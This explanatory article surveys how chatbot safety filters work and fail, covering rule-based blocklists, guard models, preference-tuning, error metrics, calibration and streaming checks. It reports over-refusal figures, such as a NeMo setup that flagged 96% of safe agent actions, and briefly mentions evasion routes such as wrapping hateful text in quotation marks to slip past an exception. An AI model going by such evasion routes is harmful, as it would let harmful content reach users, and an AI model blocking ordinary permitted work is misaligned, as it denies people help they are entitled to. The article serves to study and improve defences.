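# Why guard models and rule-based filters let harmful outputs through, and what preference-tuning adds

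## The layers that screen a chatbot's output, and how their errors are counted

A chatbot answers its users with text from a language model, the generator. Generators sometimes write text that could help someone build a weapon, that abuses a group of people or that encourages self-harm, so companies that deploy them place automatic filters between the generator and the public. Rule-based filters block text that matches hand-written words, patterns or conditions. Guard models are separate models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. What counts as harmful depends on the company's safety policy, its written statement of the content it does not allow, so the same answer can be a violation in one product and acceptable in another. Both kinds of filter pass some harmful text and block some harmless text. Many companies also use preference-tuning, a family of methods that train the generator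 on judgements of which of two or more answers is better, so that it writes harmful text less often.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how poisonous a common garden pesticide is. The question, or prompt, goes first to an input filter, which can check only the prompt and sometimes the earlier turns of the conversation. The question is ordinary, so it passes, and the generator writes a response. The prompt and response together are called an exchange. An output filter, the last check before the response reaches the user, can examine the whole exchange.

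*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a guard model of that name, uses the pesticide question to explain why screening prompts is not enough. The response may begin with harmless facts about toxicity and several paragraphs later give directions for making a poison, with nothing in the prompt to indicate that it will.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models, screens prompts and responses. Bedrock runs every check the customer has switched on against the prompt, all at once to save time. If any check fires, Bedrock discards the generator's run and sends the user a message the customer has prepared. Otherwise, it checks the response too, then returns it unchanged, replaces it with the prepared message, or masks the sensitive parts. AWS doesn't charge for the generator when a check blocks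 the prompt, but it does when the output filter blocks the response.

Some products screen only the prompt and others only the response, and a single guard model can score both in one call, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. More elaborate systems also check the documents the generator retrieves, the course of the conversation and the generator's calls to other software. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* covers all of these and describes input and output checks as the most common.

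Many chatbots show an answer while the generator is still writing it, so an output filter that waits for the end must either hold back the whole response or check it after the user has begun reading. Lenin and colleagues built their guard model to score every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, so that the application can cut a response off midway. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also sends streamed responses in segments and stops when its filter detects prohibited content, but by then the earlier segments have already arrived. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, with an error message that the customer's own software has to detect.

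A filter produces a verdict, and the application around it determines what happens next. The simplest option is to block the text. The application can also replace part of it, as when AWS swaps a name or an e-mail address for a tag, or send the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on the company's Claude Fable 5 model fires, the request goes to a less capable model instead. A third option is to log the hit and let the text through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this "detect" mode for testing a filter before it affects customers.

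According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects a plan to harm others in a conversation, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. OpenAI may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. For products that other businesses build on its models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person rather than the whole organisation.

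### Rules, guard models and preference-tuning

Rule-based filters can be simple. On Amazon Bedrock, a customer lists words and phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names, and the filter blocks exact matches. For text with a predictable format, such as an account number, the customer can write a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists both methods alongside trained classifiers, and a customer can use them together. A rule always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can look up which rule was triggered, but a rule doesn't account for what the text means.

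Guard models learn from labelled examples instead. Most are language models retrained to return a verdict, and often the category of harm, rather than a chatbot's answer. They can therefore recognise a threat or dangerous instructions even when the wording is not on any list. Their errors can be hard to trace to a single cause. The verdict usually comes from a score, and text counts as unsafe when its score reaches a threshold. Running the check on every request also takes time and computing power. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) puts typical guard models at 7 to 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and presents much smaller ones, some with fewer than 100 million, as an alternative that needs less computing power.

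Preference-tuning happens before the chatbot is released. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training moves the generator towards the kind they prefer. In RLAIF, an AI model makes the comparisons, usually guided by written principles, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator more directly on the pairs of answers. The main difference from filtering is that tuning changes what the generator writes, while a filter can withhold, trim or replace text that already exists. A well-tuned generator may decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest, leaving nothing for the output filter to catch.

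*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the guarantees of preference-tuning as statistical. Tuning makes bad answers rarer across an enormous range of possible conversations, but the training data cover only a sparse sample of them. Nothing in a tuned generator blocks a particular answer. An external filter can do so, and a company can update the filter without retraining the generator, but it works only for the harms that its categories and training examples cover.

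### From word lists to several layers

The oldest filters were word lists and toxicity scorers, built for comment sections and social media. The best-known scorer is Perspective, which Google's unit Jigsaw launched in 2017. The trade site SalesTechStar later reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, citing falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In 2023, tests on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a public chatbot called Vicuna, showed that classifiers trained on social media did substantially worse on conversations with an AI. In the same year Meta released Llama Guard, a general language model retrained to label prompts and responses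 under a safety policy of six categories. Google, IBM, Alibaba, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI have since released similar guard models.

Large developers now run several layers at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse after the event. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* still lists two older tools, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material), alongside classifiers and human review. Anthropic says it uses layers because no single mechanism is a perfect defence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

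### Counting misses and false alarms

How often a filter fails depends on what you count. Suppose people have labelled 100 responses as harmful and 100 as harmless under a safety policy. The filter blocks 80 of the harmful responses and mistakenly blocks 10 of the harmless ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 | 90 | 100 |

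All the usual measures come out of these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful items that the filter catches | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | share of harmful items that it passes | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | share of harmless items that it blocks | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Precision | share of blocked items that really are harmful | 80 / (80 + 10) = 88.9% |
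| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20) = 84.2% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (80 + 90) / 200 = 85% |

Recall and miss rate add up to one. Some publications report specificity, the share of harmless items that pass (here 90%), instead of the false-alarm rate.

Most comparisons of guard models lead with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 with excellent recall and very low precision. But F1 does not show whether a filter errs more by missing harmful items or by blocking harmless ones. A second filter that catches 90 of the 100 harmful items and wrongly blocks 24 harmless ones scores 84.1%, practically the same as the first filter, though it lets through half as many harmful items and wrongly blocks more than twice as many harmless ones.

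Accuracy is more misleading, because far less than half of real traffic is harmful. If the same filter screens 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 and misses 20, and it now blocks 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its accuracy rises from 85% to 89.9%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99% while missing every harmful response. Precision falls to 7.5%, because only 80 of the 1,070 blocked responses are harmful. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, because recall is calculated only from harmful responses and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones. They are therefore safer to carry over from one test to another, though they too will change if the new test has harder examples.

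On real test sets, too, a filter can have high accuracy while missing much of the harmful content. Only about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, so a filter that blocks nothing is about 93% accurate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that the first Llama Guard had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a miss rate of 53.0% on ToxicChat, which works out to roughly 95% accuracy. That model is now three years old, but the same problem appears with newer ones. Lenin and colleagues ran HaloGuard 2.0 on 1,689 responses from WildGuardTest, about 282 of them harmful, and counted roughly 69 false alarms and 85 misses. About 91% of its verdicts were right, but it missed 30.1% of the harmful responses.

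To interpret a miss rate, we also need to know whether it counts prompts or responses. Artificial Analysis scored guard models on prompts alone, while the HaloGuard 2.0 figures are for responses. If a user asks for arson techniques and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is safe. An input filter that passed the prompt made an error, even though nothing harmful reached the user. For the generator and its filters as a combined system, the relevant count is the number of harmful responses that reach the user.

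Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer and gets no help cannot easily tell whether a filter blocked the question or the generator declined it. Both false alarms count as over-refusal, the blocking or declining of harmless requests. XSTest, a test set designed to measure over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Developers of generators also track both unsafe responses and over-refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

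A filter that misses fewer harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks one reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. As a safety margin, the company had already set the classifiers to flag some requests it knew were probably benign. Better training can reduce this tradeoff. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. That figure doesn't directly measure misses, about which Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. The right balance between the two errors depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a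 few misses to avoid interrupting harmless conversations, whereas a single miss may be unacceptable in a clinical tool or a child-safety system.

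## Rule-based filters: what they match, what they miss and what full coverage costs

The condition in a rule-based filter may be a single word, a pattern of characters, a step in a scripted conversation or a paragraph of instructions for a model to apply. Narrow conditions are easy to check but match few phrasings. Broadening a condition covers more phrasings but makes it harder to predict what the filter will block.

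### How the rules work

The simplest rule-based filter is a blocklist. It splits a message into words and, ignoring capitalization, blocks the message if any word is on the list. If the list's author lets entries match inside longer words, an entry for "sex" blocks questions about Essex, but requiring whole-word matches makes the filter miss every plural, compound and verb ending that isn't listed.

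A regular expression covers many strings with one rule. Most payment cards carry 16 digits, often in groups of four, and this expression finds them:

`\b\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}\b`

Here `\d{4}` stands for any four digits, `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen, and `\b` for the edge of the number. An order number can have the same format, so a well-designed filter also checks the number's checksum. Card issuers choose the last digit to make this check succeed. The filter doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. Only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes.

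Regular expressions can also constrain the generator while it produces text. Ramnauth and colleagues describe software that allows only tokens that keep the text within a given pattern. A developer can use it to guarantee that a date field holds a correctly formatted date, but not that the date is right.

Dialogue rules script whole turns of a conversation. The standard example is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers write conversation flows in a small language called Colang. A pharmacy might define a type of request called "asks about dosage", store a few sample questions under it, and script a reply that refers the customer to a pharmacist. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper on IBM's competing product, reports that NeMo converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored examples with the closest vectors.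 The customer's wording doesn't have to match the developer's, but the reply depends on which examples the developer stored. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofen can my dog take?" would probably have similar vectors, although the second question should go to a vet.

Written instructions are the most flexible kind of rule. The company gives a language model a list of rules in plain prose and asks it whether each message breaks one. A message doesn't have to match a rule's exact wording, and the company can change a rule by editing a sentence. But Ramnauth and colleagues point out that describing a behaviour in a prompt doesn't guarantee it, and that small changes in phrasing or order can produce quite different responses. People can therefore read the rules but, unlike with a blocklist, can't work out the verdict from them with certainty.

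### Why matching words is not matching meaning

Suppose a blocklist for a school's chatbot includes "hang", "execute" and "breast", because those words turn up in threats and sexual messages.

| Message | Listed words | Filter's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody in this class wants you here. Do us all a favour and stay away for good." | none | pass | block, as bullying |
| "Why does my script hang when I execute it?" | hang, execute | block | pass |
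| "Does a lump in the breast always need a biopsy?" | breast | block | pass |

Deleting "hang" from the list would help the programmer, but the filter would then pass threats that use the word. Replacing "hang" with longer phrases would catch only the threats that use those phrases. Neither repair would catch the first message, which contains only ordinary words.

Hate speech research has measured both errors. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 staff members of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test sentences in 29 groups. They wrote each harmless sentence to contrast closely with a hateful one, for example "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". They tested two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two language models they had trained on labelled tweets.

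Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences but passed only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 96.2% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 84.4% of those that quote hate speech to condemn it. Perspective is a trained classifier, so trained models, like word lists, can rely on surface words. The researchers' own two models also wrongly flagged negated and quoted hate speech.

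SiftNinja's results are closer to what a word list would produce, though little is public about how it works. It caught half of the hateful sentences that contained a slur, but between 0% and 10% of each group of insults and threats without slurs. It also flagged 81.5% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use about themselves without hostility.

Better patterns cannot solve the problem of quoted sentences. If someone quotes a hateful sentence and adds "Statements like that one are deeply hurtful", any pattern that matches the sentence on its own will also match it inside the quotation. An exception for quotation marks would let anyone get hateful text past the filter by putting it in quotation marks.

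### What full coverage would cost

One response to these misses is to add more entries to the filter's list. For example, covering 500 harmful concepts in 20 languages, with 20 phrasings per concept and 10 spellings per phrasing in each language, would take 2 million entries.

| Factor | Number | Patterns so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful concepts | 500 | 500 |
| Phrasings of each concept | 20 | 10,000 |
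| Spellings of each phrasing | 10 | 100,000 |
| Languages | 20 | 2,000,000 |

These round numbers are illustrative, but the factors would multiply whatever their size. Each new concept adds 4,000 patterns, and each new language adds 100,000. At a minute per pattern to write and check, the full list would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of one person's full-time work. Running the list would take little time by comparison, because standard algorithms can search a text for millions of fixed strings in a single pass.

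The company could shorten the list to 200,000 regular expressions if each one covered all ten spellings of a phrase. It could also match by similarity, as NeMo does, and replace many of the phrasings with a few stored examples. Both methods need fewer rules because each rule matches more text, which also increases the chance that it will match something harmless.

The language factor is harder to reduce, because a translated list doesn't work well. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the hate speech tests to ten languages, leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. The spelling tests also had to be adapted for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Anyone writing a blocklist would face the same difficulty and would need someone who knows how people insult each other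 in each language.

Exceptions for context add to this total. If one pattern in 20 needs an exception for medical advice, news reporting or fiction, that makes 100,000 exceptions, and each could let harmful text through. Patterns and exceptions can't handle some cases at all. Ramnauth and colleagues note that the same response can support one person and harm another, so even a perfect list of sentences would leave the filter without the information it needs.

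### What tests of rule sets have found

The rule sets that researchers have tested are far smaller. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested filters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Rules should handle commands more easily than conversation, since commands follow a fixed grammar. Of the 300 proposed actions in the main test, Yang labelled 133 as safe, 38 as deserving a warning and 129 as dangerous enough to block. For comparison with his own system, he wrote a blocklist of 50 regular expressions for the best-known dangerous commands. He also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, as a judge.

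| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust, 170 rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 with short instructions | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails running on DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 3,558 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules, then DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

The 50 expressions were narrow enough that they never stopped a safe action, but they missed 114 of the 129 dangerous ones. On a second set of 630 actions they missed 85.2%, again with no false alarms.

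AgentTrust's 170 rules did much better, but this is only limited evidence that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough. Yang wrote the rules, designed the tests and assigned the labels. When an action in the second set exposed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the action in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the result as performance on unseen cases. The rules missed 6.4% of dangerous actions in that set, and they would probably miss a larger share of dangerous commands that he hadn't used to improve them.

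Yang's NeMo result comes from a feature that gives a language model written instructions and asks whether an input is acceptable, not from Colang's scripted dialogues. With this feature, a DeepSeek model flagged 128 of the 133 safe actions. The same model flagged about 10 when given a different set of instructions. Yang attributes the difference to NeMo's design for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. Since the model was the same, the instructions and the form of the question probably account for much of the gap. A company that filters with written rules would have to test each wording, even if two versions seem to mean the same thing.

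Regular expressions are not typically free of false alarms either. *AgentTrap* (2026) compares scanners on third-party add-ons for agents, 91 of them malicious and 50 harmless. A scanner that used only regular expressions flagged 31 of the malicious add-ons and 7 of the harmless ones, for a miss rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. A language model that reviewed the add-ons' files flagged 80 malicious add-ons and 2 harmless ones. In this test, the regular expressions therefore had both more misses and more false alarms than the language model.

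### Upkeep, conflicts and delay

Yang also ran earlier versions of AgentTrust on the current set of 300 actions. Its verdicts were correct 44.3% of the time with 22 rules, 94.0% with 68 and 97.7% with 86. The next version had 170 rules and scored 97.0%, so nearly doubling the rule set brought no gain on this test. However, Yang changed other parts of the system between versions, and some of the added rules may cover tools that the 300 actions don't involve. The later versions also include four rules that match made-up website names in the test, and without those rules the current version scores 95.0%.

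The remaining errors help explain why more rules of the same kind would add little. Three involved software packages with names that imitate well-known ones, and a filter can recognise these only with a database of real names. In two others, the same upload command could be harmless or disastrous depending on the file it sent. The rules are also written for English, and they don't cover new or unusual tools until someone adds rules for them. By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule. An operator can send unmatched actions to a person for review instead, but then the harmless ones have to wait too.

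AgentTrust rewrites each command in a standard notation before matching, so one rule can cover several ways of writing the same command. When Yang switched this step off, the miss rate on the second set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. The results on the first set, which contains few unusual notations, did not change.

As a rule set grows, its rules begin to overlap. AgentTrust's 170 rules form 14,365 pairs that could in principle disagree about the same action, and a list of two million patterns would form about two trillion. AgentTrust resolves disagreements by applying the strictest verdict. This makes the result easy to predict, but a rule that permits something can never override one that blocks it, so whoever writes the rules has to put each exception in the blocking rule itself. The software that combines the rules can also be faulty. In early versions of AgentTrust, it held back the most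 serious risk ratings. After Yang repaired it, added 18 rules and fixed the test software, the share of correct risk ratings rose from 31.3% to 76.7%.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority instead of severity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two examples. A fixed safety limit outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be made fun of outranks a default rule against abuse. The second case would be difficult to handle if the strictest rule always won.

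Rules cause almost no delay. AgentTrust's full set of rules took under two milliseconds per action, while each check by a language model took more than a second. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that stacking many checks can slow a system down and frustrate its users. DeLuca and colleagues run their checks in parallel, so the total wait is no longer than the slowest check, and adding a blocklist to a guard model causes practically no extra delay.

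Running the checks in sequence can also save time, but how much depends on the traffic. In the last row of the table, AgentTrust's rules block what they can and DeepSeek-V3 examines the rest. This combination had a median time of 8.6 milliseconds on the second test set because the rules alone settled so many cases. But more than half of the actions in that set were dangerous. In ordinary use most actions are harmless, so the rules would seldom block anything and nearly every action would go on to the slower model.

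### Where rules are the better choice

Rules work best when the form of the text is what matters. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to print card numbers can use the expression and checksum above, which would be faster and more consistent than a guard model. A rule gives the same result every time for the same text, and programmers can trace how it got there. They can therefore test it on examples before release and find the cause of any mistaken block.

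Even when a filter matches text with a fixed format, the match doesn't show how sensitive the text is. A phone number may belong to a patient or to the hospital's front desk. DeLuca and colleagues' detector for personal data therefore first finds items such as names and phone numbers, then uses the surrounding text to assess how sensitive each one is.

Word lists can also be useful for content that a company wants to exclude in any context, such as a competitor's name. A match in a harmless sentence is then not a false alarm, because the policy forbids the word itself. Whether a word is part of bullying or dangerous advice, however, depends on the context.

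### From detailed rules to principles

Companies can apply written rules to the generator as well as to a filter. They can turn the rules into training rewards, or train on broad principles, as Anthropic does with Constitutional AI. OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a target for training and testing, and the Spec's history shows how hard it is to write down every case. OpenAI described one earlier version as covering every reason its models should refuse a request. In March 2026 it still argued for explicit rules, but compared the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation.

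In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The change is smaller than it may sound. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most of the rules OpenAI dropped concerned style. Most others remain as defaults that users and developers can change, and firm limits still apply where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reads the five values as still being rules about how to act, whereas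 Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character.

Some detailed rules became unnecessary. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but later models learned to do this in training. Other rules compensate for information a model can't get. A chatbot rarely has information about a user's full situation or how its answer will be used, and in March OpenAI argued that specific guidance makes responses to similar prompts more consistent in such cases. Specific guidance also lets people outside the company tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or intended.

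A shift towards principles gives up some of that consistency. If a user asks an AI assistant to send an angry email, a rule could require it to send the email or to request confirmation every time, and a tester could check either one. Under the new Spec, the model should consider whether the user might regret the email and mention this when appropriate, but leave the decision to the user. This is probably closer to what a thoughtful human assistant would do. But careful readers could disagree about when a warning is appropriate, which would leave a tester with no agreed answer to score against.

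Worked examples could narrow the disagreement. OpenAI's standard is that one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules, except in marginal cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, where the five values often conflict. The firm limits remain more predictable, at least as written, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

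## How a guard model reaches a verdict

How much harmful text a guard model misses depends both on the scores it gives and on the threshold its operator sets for them.

### From text to probability

For each check, the application fills in a template and sends it to the guard model. The template in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains a description of the task, the safety policy, the harm categories, the conversation and the format of the answer.

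A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. A guard model's verdict depends on only two of them, usually those for "safe" and "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* gives the standard conversion, which ignores all other tokens and makes these two probabilities add up to one:

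`P(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))`

Here `u` is the logit for "unsafe" and `s` is the logit for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between them. If `u` is 2 higher than `s`, the probability is 0.88, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the text and one with a threshold of 0.9 passes it. An application can also skip the calculation and act on whichever word the model writes, which is normally equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

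The template specifies whether to judge the prompt or the response, but the prompt can still affect a guard model's verdict on the response. In one test for the same study, researchers replaced the responses with a blank space and asked three versions of Llama Guard whether the response was safe. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones.

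*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with real text. The researchers paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 for WildGuard, the Allen Institute for AI's guard model. The share hardly changed for Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses. A guard that confuses the safety of the prompt with the safety of the response may block a chatbot's refusal because the request was dangerous.

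### Where the training labels come from

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million prompts and responses. The team collected a few example prompts for each kind of harm and had language models write more. It also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so the team got those from base models, which lack that training.

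People labelled some of the training data, and several Qwen models voted on the labels for the rest. On a sample that people had labelled, the combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9. If precision and recall were both 0.9, one in ten harmful items would still be labelled safe. The team later split the data in half and used models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other. This can remove scattered mistakes, but probably not the ones that all the Qwen models make.

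The ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data also affects the verdicts. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the guard passed some borderline items it had previously blocked. The team used this effect to find what it calls "controversial" items, whose label depends on the policy.

Other developers add harmless examples on sensitive subjects. Stepanov and Smechov sorted their training data under 996 labels, including some for harmless material such as defensive cybersecurity, general medical information and replies that oppose hate speech. If the training data covered these subjects only in harmful examples, the guard model would probably block harmless text about them too.

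### Small classifiers, large guards and guards that reason

The smallest guard models are encoders, which classify text without generating any. They process the whole text at once and turn it into a list of numbers, from which a final layer calculates the probability of each label. Stepanov and Smechov's smallest model processes a typical text of 1,024 tokens in less than 10 milliseconds. Their larger models accept a list of labels along with the text, so an operator can try new categories without retraining.

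Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained encoders of 22 to 304 million parameters that also mark the words behind each verdict. To label the words, they asked a language model why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, and kept its answers only when it rejected the false premise. Their largest encoder came within about one F1 point of the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard on WildGuard's test data. On ToxicChat, which it hadn't trained on, the same encoder's F1 fell from 88% to 62%.

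Generative guards such as Llama Guard are usually much larger. The policy is part of the template, so an operator can edit it, but the model was trained on one set of categories and may not follow the new wording closely. For a bigger change, the operator may have to retrain the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for policies that change. The operator supplies a complete policy with each request, and the model reasons about how that policy applies before giving a verdict. NVIDIA has a smaller model that can either reason about a custom policy or return a quick verdict.

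Operators who write their own policies still need to test the wording. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave four general-purpose models written moderation instructions and checked, on three test sets, whether each model mostly missed harmful content or mostly raised false alarms. Rewording the policy left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. Models built to follow a policy, which the study did not test, may be less sensitive to such details.

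Reasoning makes a guard much slower. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) measured a guard for text and images that wrote about 238 tokens of reasoning and took 10 seconds per verdict. Na's own guard, which returns a score without writing anything, took 68 milliseconds. It did slightly better at classifying responses, while the reasoning guard did better at classifying prompts, mainly those with images.

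When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Its verdicts also weren't more accurate when the reasoning was longer. This suggests the reasoning often has little influence on the verdict, though Na tested only one such guard, and it was built on a different model from his own. His tests also used fixed harm categories, and reasoning may be more useful when the guard has to apply an unfamiliar policy with several exceptions.

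### Checking a response as the generator writes it

Stream Qwen3Guard, a second version of Alibaba's model, gives a new verdict after every token, as HaloGuard 2.0 does. It has two classification heads, which are small sets of layers attached to the end of the language model. One judges the user's prompt once, when the prompt is complete, and the other judges the response token by token. Each head returns a severity level and a category of harm.

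To train the response head, the Qwen team needed a label for every token, but its data had only one label per response. In the earlier pesticide example, the label "unsafe" would apply to the whole response and wouldn't show where the harm begins.

The team automatically located the token where each response became harmful. It cut the response off after each token, had several language models continue from there, and used the ordinary Qwen3Guard to judge the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token was a candidate for the start of the harmful part. However, a language model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful direction, so a larger Qwen model also judged the opening by itself. The harmful part began at the first token that both checks flagged. The team labelled everything before it safe and gave the rest the label of the whole response.

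In use, Stream Qwen3Guard flags a response only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. Suppose the guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A harmless response of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.05% chance of two in a row. Real errors tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens share the same context, so the rule will reduce false flags by less than in this calculation.

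Judging an unfinished response is harder than judging a complete one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that the streaming version scores about two F1 points lower on average than the ordinary version. The smallest model loses far more on one multilingual set of prompts, where its score falls from 74.8 to 64.4. In return, the streaming version processes each token only once, while the ordinary version would have to start over every time it checked a growing response.

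The streaming version's accuracy at finding where harm begins is less certain. The Qwen team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses and found that Stream Qwen3Guard tended to step in too early. They think it reacts to individual keywords. The two results are partly compatible, because a flag can come too early and still fall in the right sentence. Both teams were also testing their own products, and Fang and colleagues' alternative needs no token labels.

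A fast ordinary guard can instead check the response after each sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, Na's guard stopped 95% of harmful responses before they were complete, typically after 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Every check can raise a false alarm, so a threshold that works for finished responses may be too low when the guard checks after each sentence.

### What a score of 0.9 means

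A score of 0.9 suggests a 90% chance that the text is harmful. A guard is well calibrated if its verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard makes 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 65% confidence and gets 60 right. The differences are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 10%.

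*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The first Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts, ranging from 9.0% on one dataset to 68.1% on another. The main problem was overconfidence. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, reached most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

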